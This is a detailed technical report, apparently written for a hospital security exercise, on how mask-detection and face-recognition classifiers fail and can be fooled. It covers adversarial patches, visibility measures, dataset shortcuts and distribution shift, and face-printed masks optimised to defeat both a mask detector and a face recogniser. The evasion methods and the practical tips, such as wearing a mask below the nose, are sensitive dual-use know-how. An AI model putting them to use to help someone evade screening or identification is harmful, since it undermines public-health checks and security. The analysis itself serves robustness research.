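Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, limited the area of the change instead of its strength. VGG16, a classifier of everyday objects, labelled their photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a small printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence.

They computed the patch p by solving

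p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr( t | A(p, x, l, r) ) ].

A is the operation that rotates and resizes the patch according to r, then pastes it into a photograph x at location l. Pr is the probability that the model then gives to the target label t, and E is the average over randomly drawn photographs, locations, angles and sizes. The attacker's software pastes the current patch into a batch of random photographs, uses backpropagation to compute how each pixel of the patch affects the target's probability, adjusts the patch and repeats. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the open-source library that Masís uses, *art.attacks.evasion* by default rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees, scales it by a factor between 0.1 and 1.0, and allows 500 rounds.

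The logarithm favours reliable patches. Suppose one patch gives the target label a probability of 0.90 at two angles and 0.05 at a third, while another gives 0.60 at all three. The first has a higher average probability (0.62 against 0.60) but a lower average logarithm (−1.07 against −0.51). The optimiser therefore selects the second, which works moderately well at every angle and is the better choice for somebody walking past a camera.

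Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of averaging under the name expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their average included lighting, which Brown and colleagues had left out. For flat pictures, they sampled sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifts in position, brightness changes of up to 0.05, and random noise. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs with this method and tested each under 1,000 random conditions. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the tests.

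They then made solid objects with a 3D printer. For these, the simulated lighting could halve or double the brightness, and the colours could shift to allow for printing errors. Inception v3 labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100.

An attack that must work under more conditions generally needs a larger change. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack needed a smaller change to work under rotations of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. They give no guarantee for conditions outside the sampled range, so a patch optimised for a well-lit lobby might fail in an entrance with the sun behind the visitor.

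A patch meant to work in any scene also has to be much bigger than one made for a single known picture. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an earlier attack that fooled a model on most 32-by-32 images by changing one pixel. In that attack, the attacker knew the picture in advance and accepted any wrong label. Brown and colleagues' patch had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

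A mask check may be easier to fool because the face detector crops each face to roughly the same size and position. The attacker could optimize the patch for a narrower range of conditions and might manage with a smaller one. But a mask check may also be harder to fool. Brown and colleagues believe their patch works because a classifier must pick one label for a scene with several objects, and the patch is more striking than anything else in view. A face crop contains no competing object, so the patch would have to outweigh the evidence of a bare nose and mouth.

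If the patch covers the mouth, it may also work because it resembles a mask. An experimenter could check this by testing a plain piece of paper of the same size. Brown and colleagues ran a comparable check with a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the optimised patch.

### Putting a number on visibility

Epsilon is a poor measure for comparing a patch with faint noise, because a patch can change a pixel from black to white. Researchers often report two other scores, both borrowed from work on image compression.

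The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between old and new pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE),

in decibels, and a higher score means a smaller change. Compressed photographs typically score between 30 and 50 decibels against their originals, and above about 40 most people would struggle to see a difference. FGSM moves practically every value by epsilon, so its mean squared error is about ε². At Sheikh and Zafar's largest epsilon of 0.009, that gives 40.9 decibels.

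PSNR doesn't take account of where the changes are. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, tries to follow human vision more closely by comparing small windows of the two pictures. For a window a in the original and the matching window b in the altered picture,

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)).

The μ terms are the average brightness of each window. The σ² terms are the variances, which measure contrast, and σₐ_b is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns agree. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this scale, that keep the fraction stable in dark or plain areas. A picture's score is the average over all its windows. Identical pictures score 1, and a score above roughly 0.95 usually means the difference is hard to notice.

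The values below are calculated from the formulas, with FGSM's pattern treated as noise unrelated to the picture. The textured area has a standard deviation of 0.1. The patch covers a tenth of the picture and typically changes the pixels under it by 0.4.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM, plain area | SSIM, textured area |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.009 | 40.9 dB | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.063 (16 grey levels) | 24.0 dB | 0.19 | 0.84 |
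| FGSM, epsilon 0.13 | 17.7 dB | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Patch over a tenth of the picture | 18.0 dB | about 0.90 for the whole picture | about 0.90 for the whole picture |

Panigrahi and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.13 against their live mask detector. Noise of that strength and the patch are almost equally visible by PSNR, but the patch looks far milder by SSIM because nine tenths of the windows are untouched and score 1. Neither score measures how a guard would react to them. A guard might blame the noise on a bad camera but would immediately notice a patch on the visitor's face.

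SSIM also drops for faint noise on plain surfaces, where barely visible noise of 0.009 scores only 0.92. Much of a masked face is plain cloth, so the same noise could score worse on masked faces than on bare ones. Athalye and colleagues instead measured the distance between colours in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

### Who would notice?

An attacker can also disguise a patch instead of shrinking it. Brown and colleagues made theirs look more like tie-dye and cut it into a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. For masks, the evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' printed patterns. Their noise-based version fooled both the mask detector and face recognition but made the face look less natural. They then tried filtering the image instead, which made the face look more natural and still fooled the mask detector.

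Newer work suggests that natural-looking patches are weaker partly because the search for them is too restricted. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, used an image generator to make natural-looking patches that hide people from person detectors. When they restricted the generator to pictures of a dog, the average precision of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, was 56.53% on the attacked images. When the search could drift towards other subjects, it fell to 22.87%. When 45 people each picked the four most natural patches, 75.56% of them included the paper's best patch. But the seven rival methods tested were also designed to look natural, so the comparison can't show that natural-looking patches work as well as conspicuous ones. The percentages also don't carry over to mask checks, because person detectors look for whole bodies.

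How much an attack needs to be disguised depends on who is watching. *Adversarial Mask*, a study of face recognition, warns that conspicuous attacks may raise suspicion in places such as airports. Brown and colleagues argue that many systems run without anyone checking each picture, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, surveyed current research and concluded that imperceptibility is not enough to characterise real-world threats.

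An automatic check would appeal to Masís's hospital because it frees the guards for other work. At an entrance with no guard, a visitor has little reason to make a patch subtle. Faint noise makes more sense for an employee who can get into the video system but has a colleague watching the screens. Of the five attacks in the exercise, only the patch is plausible for an ordinary visitor.

Printed patterns can also target the face detection stage, which runs before the mask classifier. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, a 2019 paper, describes black-and-white prints that defeated a common face detector when people attached them to a medical mask or directly to the face. Such prints make the detector miss the face rather than make the classifier wrongly report a mask.

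| Attack | What it changes | How visible it is | Access the attacker needs | Could it exist outside a computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, small epsilon | Practically every pixel, by the same small amount | Barely or not at all | The model's gradients and the image on its way to the classifier | Doubtful: tests on whole printed pictures conflict, and nobody can wear the pattern |
| FGSM, large epsilon | Practically every pixel, strongly | Obvious grain | The same | More likely to survive printing, but still covers the whole picture |
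| Basic iterative method and PGD | Up to every pixel, within epsilon | Like FGSM at the same epsilon, often finer | The same, with more computing | As for FGSM |
| Carlini and Wagner | As little as possible, mostly where it has most effect | Usually the least visible | The same, with much more computing | Unlikely with κ at zero, since Athalye and colleagues note that small transformations often undo such attacks |
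| Adversarial patch | One region, without limit | Obvious, unless disguised | Gradients of the model or of similar ones, then only a printer | Yes: Brown and colleagues fooled an object classifier with a printed sticker |

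## Which mask colours, styles and face coverings do detectors get wrong without any attack?

Mask classifiers also make mistakes on pictures without patches or other tampering. Many of these mistakes come from distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a model was trained on and the ones it processes in use. A classifier trained only on light-blue surgical masks may do badly on black cloth ones, and testing it on more light-blue masks won't reveal the problem.

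Detectors often make these mistakes because they have learned a shortcut. Training reinforces any feature that separates the labels in the training pictures. If every masked face there has a light-blue area below the eyes and no bare face does, the model can bring its loss close to zero by detecting light blue, without learning whether the mask covers the nose and mouth. Such a model would raise a false alarm over a properly worn red mask and might wrongly accept a light-blue scarf.

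### Drawing masks onto portraits

There were few photographs of badly worn masks in 2020, so Cabani, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) made some with software for *MaskedFace-Net*, one of the two picture sources in Masís's hospital exercise. They started from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public set of 70,000 varied portraits. The software found the face in each portrait and located 68 landmarks on it. It then warped a picture of a mask so that 12 points, which the researchers had marked by hand around the mask's outline, lined up with 12 of the landmarks.

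Matching the mask to different facial landmarks made it cover the whole lower face or expose the nose, the chin, or both the nose and the mouth. Random shifts of up to two points varied the fit. This produced 137,016 images, 49% of them with correctly worn masks. About 80% of the incorrectly worn masks expose only the nose. Cabani and colleagues later cut the collection to 133,783 images.

The method favours easy faces because the software found no face in 177 portraits where an arm or hand was in the way, and Cabani and colleagues deleted images with badly fitted masks, often profile views. In *Masked Faces in Context (MASON) for Masked Face Detection and Classification*, a master's thesis at the University of Minnesota, Shield (2023) also points out that every mask is the same blue surgical one and is drawn on top of any hand or microphone in front of the face.

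MaskedFace-Net also contains no bare faces, so developers tend to use the original FFHQ portraits as the unmasked examples. Each masked picture then differs from its bare counterpart only by the pasted mask, so a detector can tell the two apart by any trace of the pasting, such as the mask's colour, a hard edge or lighting that doesn't match the face.

### From drawn masks to photographed ones

In *Mask and respirator detection*, Marceddu, Ferrero and Montrucchio (2022) trained ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, on about 48,000 of these images and portraits. It made 16 errors on about 30,000 test images of the same kind, an accuracy of 99.96%. They also tested it on 1,222 selfies from 42 volunteers, who wore surgical masks, cloth masks and respirators in various correct and incorrect ways. Accuracy fell to 18.33%, or 24.71% under a looser definition of a properly worn mask.

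Eyiokur, Ekenel and Waibel (2021), in *Unconstrained Face Mask & Face Hand Datasets*, found a similar collapse with two other networks. They compared MaskedFace-Net with several sets of photographs, including their own ISL-UFMD and a small public set from the data-science site Kaggle. All the tests used three labels.

| Training images | Test images | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
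| 211,936 drawn masks and FFHQ portraits | 21,816 photographs (ISL-UFMD) | 51.49% | 51.39% |
| The same | 4,080 photographs (Kaggle) | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| 97,842 photographs (RMFD and RWMFD) | 21,816 photographs (ISL-UFMD) | 86.59% | 88.92% |
| The same | 4,080 photographs (Kaggle) | 91.07% | 88.4% |
| 20,764 photographs (ISL-UFMD) | 4,080 photographs (Kaggle) | 95.71% | 94.7% |
| The same | 133,782 drawn masks (MaskedFace-Net) | 88.11% | 91.42% |

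Bare faces make up 49.0% of ISL-UFMD and 17.6% of the Kaggle set, so a model that labelled every face "no mask" would have scored almost as well as the two networks in the top two rows. Those networks probably labelled nearly every face that way. Marceddu and colleagues likewise concluded that their network had only learned to recognise people without masks. At a hospital door, such a checker would raise a false alarm for nearly everyone wearing a mask.

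Colour alone probably doesn't explain such a complete failure, since blue surgical masks are common in photographs too. The networks may have relied on a narrower cue, such as the edge of the pasted mask. Recolouring only the masks in a set of photographs would test the colour explanation more cleanly.

Fasfous, Vemparala and colleagues (2021), in *BinaryCoP*, were more optimistic about drawn masks. Their network, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, reached 98% accuracy on MaskedFace-Net. They also made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each label. When the wearer's hair or headgear was a similar light blue to the mask, a comparison network with ordinary weights seemed to rely more on that region, while the simpler network still relied on the face. This hints that the ordinary network uses colour as a shortcut. But the maps cover only pictures that all the networks classified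 correctly, so they can't show that blue hair or headgear causes errors, or that the simpler network would cope with unfamiliar masks.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

*WearMask* (2021) describes a mask detector that runs in a web browser. Its developers used real photographs because they thought generated masks would affect how well the model generalised. They took the masked faces from MAFA, a 2017 collection of 30,811 internet images with 35,806 masked faces. In MAFA, a face counts as masked if anything covers part of it, and Shield found a fan, a hand and a theatre mask among the examples. Zhang and colleagues report that developers generally consider MAFA less suitable for training pandemic surveillance systems because some of the real masks leave the nose bare.

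*How to Correctly Detect Face-Masks for COVID-19 from Visual Information?* introduced FMLD, a relabelled collection of images from MAFA and the general face-detection set WIDER FACE. It has 29,532 correctly masked faces, 32,012 bare faces and only 1,528 with an incorrectly worn mask (2.4% of the total).

Combining MAFA and WIDER FACE may have created another shortcut. Kantarcı, Ofli and colleagues (2022) note in *Bias-Aware Face Mask Detection Dataset* that the faces in MAFA are mostly Asian and masked, while those in WIDER FACE are mostly white and unmasked. A model could lower its training error by associating masks with race. If it did, it would be more likely to wrongly pass unmasked Asian visitors and wrongly flag masked white visitors.

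Kantarcı and colleagues built an alternative, BAFMD, from 6,264 Twitter images with 13,492 masked and 3,118 bare faces. They started with Los Angeles County because of its diversity, then added 56 countries to find more faces from under-represented groups. They trained two detectors on each collection and measured mean average precision, the average precision across all labels.

| Detector | Training set | Tested on FMLD | Tested on BAFMD |
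|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | FMLD | 91.9% | 60.2% |
| RetinaFace | BAFMD | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| YOLOv5 | FMLD | 92.2% | 72.9% |
| YOLOv5 | BAFMD | 84.5% | 86.9% |

Scores on the 798 BAFMD test images are 13 to 14 points lower when a detector is trained on FMLD instead of BAFMD. Scores on the FMLD test images fall by about 8 points when it is trained on BAFMD instead of FMLD. BAFMD therefore seems to prepare a detector better for unfamiliar pictures, but it also has more varied mask designs and more crowded scenes, so the gain can't be attributed to racial balance. Kantarcı and colleagues don't give error rates by race, age or gender. A detector could plausibly link masks with race, but their experiment doesn't measure this.

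### Mask type, pose and age

Shield breaks the errors down by type of mask and wearer. The thesis introduces MASON, a set of pandemic photographs with 7,716 labelled faces, and compares classifiers trained on MASON, MaskedFace-Net and RMFD. RMFD has about 5,000 masked and 90,000 unmasked pictures of 525 people. The classifiers have two labels, and a badly worn mask counts as "not masked". The error rates here are calculated from Shield's figures for a separately collected test set.

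| Training set | Accuracy | False alarms among masked faces | False passes among other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedFace-Net | 69% | 38% | 14% |
| RMFD | 85% | 3% | 44% |
| MASON | 90% | 2% | 30% |

The model trained on drawn masks has the worst accuracy but lets through the fewest people without a properly worn mask. The other two score higher partly because about 71% of the test faces are properly masked, so a model biased towards "masked" does well. Even the best of the three passes three in ten of the people it should stop. RMFD's labels may partly explain the 44%, since, according to *Detection of a facemask in real-time using deep learning methods* (2024), some faces labelled as masked have badly worn masks.

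| Test faces | MaskedFace-Net | RMFD | MASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask other than the common blue surgical type | 51.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Face shield | 57.1% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Glasses | 65.5% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Head covering | 80.8% | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Facing forwards | 75.1% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Facing sideways | 61.3% | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Facing down | 51.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Child | 62.8% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
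| Adult | 64.4% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Senior | 82.1% | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| Smallest faces (under about 37 by 37 pixels) | 71.4% | 72.4% | 81.9% |

The first row comes closest to measuring the effect of colour and style. The model trained on blue surgical masks gets nearly half of the faces in it wrong, while the two models trained on photographs get almost all of them right. Most of these faces presumably wear their masks properly, so the errors are mainly false alarms. But the category includes every mask that doesn't look like the usual blue one, from flowered cloth masks to plain white respirators, so the row can't separate the effect of colour from that of shape or fabric.

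The smaller differences may not be reliable, because Shield doesn't report how many faces are in each category. The age groups also can't cover the whole test set, because the RMFD model scores above its overall accuracy of 85% in all three. If every test face belonged to one of the groups, at least one score would be 85% or lower.

Unusual masks also cause errors in face detection, before the classifier runs. Shield trained a face detector on MASON that found only 68.5% of faces in non-surgical masks and 71.4% of those behind face shields. A detector trained on MAFA found 39.2% and 53.1%, respectively. *Joint Masked Face Recognition and Temperature Measurement System Using Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its system usually misses masked people with long fringes and has difficulty locating a face when the mask is the same colour as the background. The system recognises masked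 people rather than checking their masks, but a missed face would also prevent a mask check.

### A bare nose or chin

Marceddu and colleagues' selfies include six wrong ways to wear a mask, such as under the nose, hanging from one ear and on the forehead. They tested their own network and a public one trained on FMLD. The public network had scored 98.93% on its own data, and it recognised every bare face among the selfies, but it wrongly passed about 29% of the masks worn under the nose as "correctly worn".

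It did far worse when the mask sat on the tip of the nose or was folded up above the chin, with an error rate of about 95% for both. Its overall accuracy was 94.19% if those two positions counted as wearing the mask correctly and 75.2% if they didn't. Marceddu and colleagues consider both incorrect because air escapes around the edges, though a guard might well accept them.

Badly worn masks are rare in the training photographs, which also makes the test results for them unreliable. Eyiokur and colleagues had only 500 such photographs and kept about 25 for testing. The networks they compared had overall accuracies between 95.63% and 98.20%, but detected between 38.9% and 88.0% of the badly worn masks. Detecting one more or one fewer of these masks changes that share by about four percentage points.

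A mask under the chin is easier to catch than one below the nose, presumably because the whole face is visible. In an example from *Multistage Framework for Automatic Face Mask Detection Using Deep Learning*, the first stage, which only checks whether a mask is present, labels a mask below the chin "no mask" and one below the nose "mask".

### Hands, scarves, beards and paint

Some early mask checkers chose a label according to which facial features were visible, without checking for a mask. Shield mentions several, including the original baseline for MaskedFace-Net. In the simplest version, a face showing the nose but not the mouth is labelled "incorrectly masked", and a face showing neither passes, so a hand, a scarf or a raised newspaper covering both would pass too.

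A classifier can learn to tell a hand from a mask only if its training labels distinguish the two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Masked Faces* (2024) describes a dataset that takes 4,188 images from MAFA and labels faces covered by hands or other objects as "without mask", although MAFA itself labels such faces as masked. Detectors trained on the same photographs but with different labels can therefore give opposite answers for a person covering their mouth with a hand.

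There is little evidence on scarves and beards. Shield shows one face partly hidden by a headscarf and glasses. The RMFD model wrongly labelled it "masked", while the other two models got it right. The searches used to collect MASON included bearded faces, but Shield reports no separate score for them.

In a 2020 test by the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson, general image-tagging services from Google, Microsoft and IBM tended to mistake masks for beards on men and for duct tape on women, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs*. Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias* reports that the test used 265 pictures of men and 265 of women. These services assign tags from a huge range, so their mistakes don't predict how a mask checker would treat a beard.

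The last row of Eyiokur and colleagues' results gives better evidence on masks drawn on an image. Every mask in that test was drawn over an image of a bare face, and MobileNetV2, trained on photographs, gave the intended label to 88.11% of the pictures. Even if all its errors were on the drawings of correctly worn masks, it accepted at least 76% of those as real. A classifier's only input is pixels, so it cannot distinguish a convincing drawing of a mask from a real one.

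Paint on skin might work in the same way, but in the known case it fooled people, not a detector. In April 2021, supermarket guards in Bali refused entry to Leia Se, a Russian influencer, because she wore no mask. She came back with a surgical mask painted on her face and got in, while the YouTuber Josh Paler Lin filmed her. CityNews' *Two influencers ordered off Bali after fake mask video prank* (2021) and South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese, Russian influencers kicked out of Bali over fake mask video prank* both report that the authorities ordered the pair off the island. Fasfous and colleagues included face paint among their heat-map examples, but again only in pictures that the networks had classified correctly, so it is still unknown whether a painted mask would fool an automated check.

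### Using these mistakes on purpose

FGSM needs the model's gradients, and even a printed patch needs an optimiser, but a visitor who wants a false pass can just pull the mask below the nose and see whether the lamp turns green. If each try had an independent 29% chance of success, the chance of at least one pass in three tries would be 64%. In practice, the same face in the same mask will probably get much the same result each time, so varying the mask, its position or the angle of the head makes more sense. Once something works, the visitor can use it again the next day, and if a guard notices, a mask below the nose looks like carelessness.

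False alarms can be just as easy to cause. If a checker was trained on drawn blue masks, an employee who wears a patterned cloth mask and looks down at a phone while walking in could have a good chance of setting off the alert, despite following the rule.

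## Can a mask printed with a face go undetected?

An unusual mask can set off a false alarm by accident, and a printed face is the pattern that looks most like a bare one. Faced masks, which are printed with the lower half of a human face, went on sale within months of the start of the pandemic. According to The Himalayan Times' *Belgian faceprint scheme gives coronavirus masks the human touch* (2020), the Belgian businessman Charles de Bellefroid sold masks printed with the customer's own features for 19.99 euros. Customers photographed themselves with an app, and the mask came by post a few days later. Mishra, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) report in *Indian Masked Faces in the Wild Dataset* that face-printed masks had also gained some popularity, and that some show a whole face instead of the lower half. They expected these masks to cause trouble for face recognition, the only task they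 tested.

De Bellefroid's customers wanted to look friendlier, while Zhu and colleagues considered a suspect who wants to get past a face recognition system that also checks for masks. They tested how often a mask detector recognizes a mask with a face on it, first in edited pictures and then, on a small scale, with prints.

### Why both systems have to fail

A face recogniser turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists stored for known people. If the closest stored list is similar enough, the system reports a match. Because masks make matches less reliable, the mask detector flags covered faces for the operator.

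A plain mask might prevent the suspect from being matched, but the mask detector would flag it. A mask printed with the suspect's own mouth and chin might get past the detector, but it would give the recogniser some of the features that a plain mask hides. Zhu and colleagues therefore took the printed lower face from a photograph of another person, called the template. If the mask detector classifies the print as skin and the recogniser treats it as part of the wearer's face, the system compares a mixture of two people's faces with its records and raises no alert.

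*Adversarial Mask* provides some evidence that a mask printed with a face can hinder face recognition. A camera system recognised volunteers in about 30% of frames when they wore masks printed with a different lower face, compared with 53% when they wore blue masks. The system had no mask detector, so the test doesn't show whether the printed masks would go undetected.

### Fitting another face to the wearer

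A rectangle cut from one portrait and pasted onto another would look wrong because jaw widths and head angles differ. Zhu and colleagues' first version, Delaunay-based masking, avoids this by cutting the lower face into triangles and reshaping each one separately.

The software locates matching landmarks, such as points along the jaw, in the template and in the wearer's picture. It then joins neighbouring landmarks into triangles. A Delaunay triangulation does this so that the circle through the corners of any triangle has no other landmark inside it. Where possible, this rule avoids long, thin triangles, which tend to smear a picture when the software stretches them.

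Each triangle in the template now has a partner on the wearer's face. Any point p in a template triangle with corners a₁, a₂ and a₃ is a weighted mixture of the corners,

p = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1,

and the matching point on the wearer uses the same weights with the partner's corners b₁, b₂ and b₃:

p′ = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃.

Suppose a triangle on the template has corners at (10, 10), (50, 10) and (30, 40), in pixels, and the matching triangle on the wearer has corners at (100, 200), (160, 204) and (128, 250). With corner weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the template point is (26, 16) and the matching point is (123.6, 211.2). The software copies the colour across and repeats this for every other point in the triangle. Neighbouring triangles share an edge, and a point on that edge lands in the same place whichever triangle the software uses, so the printed face has no gaps.

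The result simulates a perfectly fitting mask printed with a face. Making this version requires no knowledge of the recogniser or the mask detector. The other two versions adjust the same fitted face to fool both models.

### The joint objective

In simplified notation, the adjustment looks for the printed pattern that maximises

D( R(x′), R(x) ) − α · J( M(x′), "not masked" ).

Here x is the wearer's original picture and x′ is the same picture with the face-printed mask on. R is the recogniser, which produces a list of numbers for each picture, and D is the distance between the two lists. A larger distance makes the system less likely to match the masked picture to the wearer.

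The second term involves the mask detector, M. J is the loss for the label "not masked", which is small when M classifies the face as bare with high confidence. The minus sign means that lowering this loss improves the optimiser's objective, so the attack is targeted at that label.

The weight α (alpha) sets how much the mask detector matters compared with the recogniser. The two patterns below have made-up values.

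| Pattern | Distance D | Probability of "not masked" | Loss J | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.40 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Pattern A hides the identity better, but the detector will almost certainly report the mask. The optimiser selects B when α is 1 but A when α is 0.05, a bad choice for the suspect. In a sum like this, success at one goal can always make up for failure at the other, so a high total doesn't guarantee that both systems fail on the same face.

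For the same reason, separate failure rates for the two systems don't give the suspect's chance of success. If a mask detector missed 93 of 100 faced masks and a recogniser failed on 80 of the same 100 faces, both would have failed on between 73 and 80 of them.

### Noise and filtering

The second version adds optimised noise to the fitted face. Zhu and colleagues compute the noise from the gradient, as in FGSM.

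The noise made the face look less natural, so their third version instead uses pixel-wise filtering, which replaces each pixel value with a weighted mixture of the values around it:

x′ₚ = Σ Kₚ(q) · x_q,

where q runs over the pixel p and its neighbours, and Kₚ(q) is the weight that p gives to q. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. Here every pixel has its own set, and the optimiser chooses the weights to serve the joint objective.

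If three neighbouring pixels have values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, weights of 0, 1 and 0 leave the middle one at 0.50. Weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 raise it to 0.525, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 lower it to 0.46. So the optimiser can brighten or darken a pixel by changing how much weight each neighbour gets.

If a filter's weights are positive and add up to 1, each new pixel value lies between the lowest and highest of the old values it combines. Such a filter can't put a bright speck on a smooth cheek, and it leaves an even area unchanged. Noise can add specks and alter even areas, which is probably why the filtered faces looked more natural.

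### How often the detector still found the mask

Zhu and colleagues' mask detector was based on RetinaNet, a one-step object detector. They also tested plain masks, with and without adversarial noise. The last column is calculated from their detection rates.

| Mask in the edited picture | Detector found the mask | Detector did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.53% | 9.47% |
| Plain, with FGSM noise | 62.10% | 37.90% |
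| Plain, with repeated FGSM noise | 39.41% | 60.59% |
| Faced, not optimised | 27.74% | 72.26% |
| Faced, with optimised noise | 7.30% | 92.70% |
| Faced, with optimised filtering | 6.95% | 93.05% |

Repeated FGSM, which had full access to the detector, lowered the detection rate by 51 percentage points (third row). A picture of a chin and mouth lowered it more, by 63 points, although it was fitted without any knowledge of the detector (fourth row).

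Optimisation still helped a lot in the edited pictures. Noise and filtering each removed about three quarters of the detections that remained with the ordinary faced mask. Filtering was more effective than noise by only 0.35 percentage points, or about one picture in 290, so the main reason to prefer it is that it looks better.

The last two rows describe a white-box attack, because Zhu and colleagues optimised the patterns on the same mask detector they tested. They ran black-box tests only on face recognisers, so it is unknown how well the optimised noise or filtering would transfer to a mask detector the attacker had never seen.

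The ordinary faced mask was not tuned to a particular detector, so its effect doesn't depend on such tuning transferring to another one, and an outsider with a photo printer could copy the idea. Its 27.74% is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve than the 7% of the optimised versions. However, that result comes from a single detector, and another might have learned to rely on other features, such as the straps or the upper edge of the mask.

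### Why a printed mouth is so effective

The obvious difference between a bare face and a masked one is that the bare face shows a nose and a mouth. *Unconstrained face mask and face-hand interaction datasets* includes heat maps of the regions that most influenced an Inception-v3 mask classifier. These regions were in the middle of the face, particularly the nose and mouth. In one picture, the mask covered the mouth but not the nose, and the classifier correctly labeled it as badly worn.

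A detector that relies on this region could mistake a mask printed with a face for a bare face, since the print supplies the features it uses. The heat maps come from a different network, so they make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it for Zhu and colleagues' detector. An experimenter could test the explanation by printing masks with only a nose, only a mouth, or plain skin colour, and comparing the detection rates.

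It is clearer how a printed face could fool the early mask checkers that look for a nose and a mouth separately. The one that Ding and colleagues describe reports "no mask" whenever it finds a mouth, so if it detects a mouth printed on a mask, it will wrongly report that the wearer has no mask.

The training pictures probably also matter. Zhu and colleagues' detector seems to have been trained on the AIZOO dataset, named after the Chinese company that released it. They cite a dataset with 1,839 validation images, and *Mask or Non-Mask?* (2021) gives the same number for AIZOO, although this doesn't prove that the two datasets are the same. *Development of a face mask detection pipeline for mask-wearing monitoring* (2021) reports that AIZOO combines parts of WIDER FACE and MAFA, and that almost 78% of the 13,593 faces in its training set are unmasked.

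If this is the right dataset, the detector learned from more than 10,000 bare faces and roughly 3,000 masked ones. MAFA dates from 2017, when people had little reason to print faces on masks, so few of those 3,000 are likely to show a mask printed with a face. Nearly every visible mouth in the training data would therefore have belonged to someone without a mask. The failure would then be another case of distribution shift, like the trouble with unfamiliar colours, except that these unfamiliar masks look like bare faces.

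### Twenty faces on paper

Zhu and colleagues also tested on 20 faces whether the effect would survive printing. They printed the images, photographed the prints, and digitally pasted the photographed masks back onto the faces. They then ran the mask detector on the resulting pictures.

| Mask | Found in edited pictures | Found after printing | Faces, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.53% | 100% | 20 |
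| Plain, with repeated FGSM noise | 39.41% | 95% | 19 |
| Faced, not optimised | 27.74% | 10% | 2 |
| Faced, with optimised noise | 7.30% | 10% | 2 |
| Faced, with optimised filtering | 6.95% | 10% | 2 |

The noise on the plain mask had almost no effect after printing. The detector found 19 of the 20 masks, but would have found only about 8 if the noise had worked as well as it did in the edited pictures. Faint noise depends on exact pixel values, which both the printer and the camera change. A mouth is a large shape with strong contrast, so it stays recognisable when the colours shift and the edges blur.

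The ordinary faced mask did as well as the two optimised ones, so the test gives no evidence that optimising the design helps an attacker who prints the mask, though it can't rule out a benefit. If the rates from the edited pictures had held exactly, the detector would have found the ordinary faced mask on five or six faces and each optimised one on one or two. Even then, the detector would by chance find the ordinary mask on two or fewer faces, as it did here, in about one in 18 such tests.

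With 2 detections in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. All three rates from the edited pictures fall within that range. The test would have needed roughly 50 faces for each mask to have a good chance of showing a difference as large as the one in the edited pictures.

The gap between masks printed with a face and plain masks is too large to be due to chance. The plain mask with noise was detected 19 times in 20, which is consistent with a true detection rate of about 75% or higher, well above the range for the masks with faces.

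A larger problem is that nobody wore a mask in this test. The photographed print was pasted back onto the picture in its proper place, so the printed mouth stayed in line with the eyes above it. On a real face, the fabric stretches over the nose, folds at the sides and slips when the wearer talks. If the wearer turns, the printed nose stays flat. A real mask also has straps, and its upper edge may cast a shadow or catch the light differently from the skin.

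Most of these differences give the detector extra clues, so the true detection rate for worn face-printed masks is probably higher than 10%. How much higher is hard to guess and presumably depends on the camera, because a blurred picture from the far end of a corridor would hide a strap or seam that is obvious at a door. An experiment to settle this would need only some volunteers, a few face-printed masks like de Bellefroid's, and a mask detector. Mishra and colleagues' collection of 630 pictures of masked people includes printed masks, and could supply a first test without new photographs if enough of those prints show faces.

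*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) tested three common face detectors on people wearing T-shirts with printed faces. When the people also wore face masks, MTCNN and RetinaFace still found the real face every time, and dlib found it in 92.04% of cases. These results don't measure whether a detector notices a mask.

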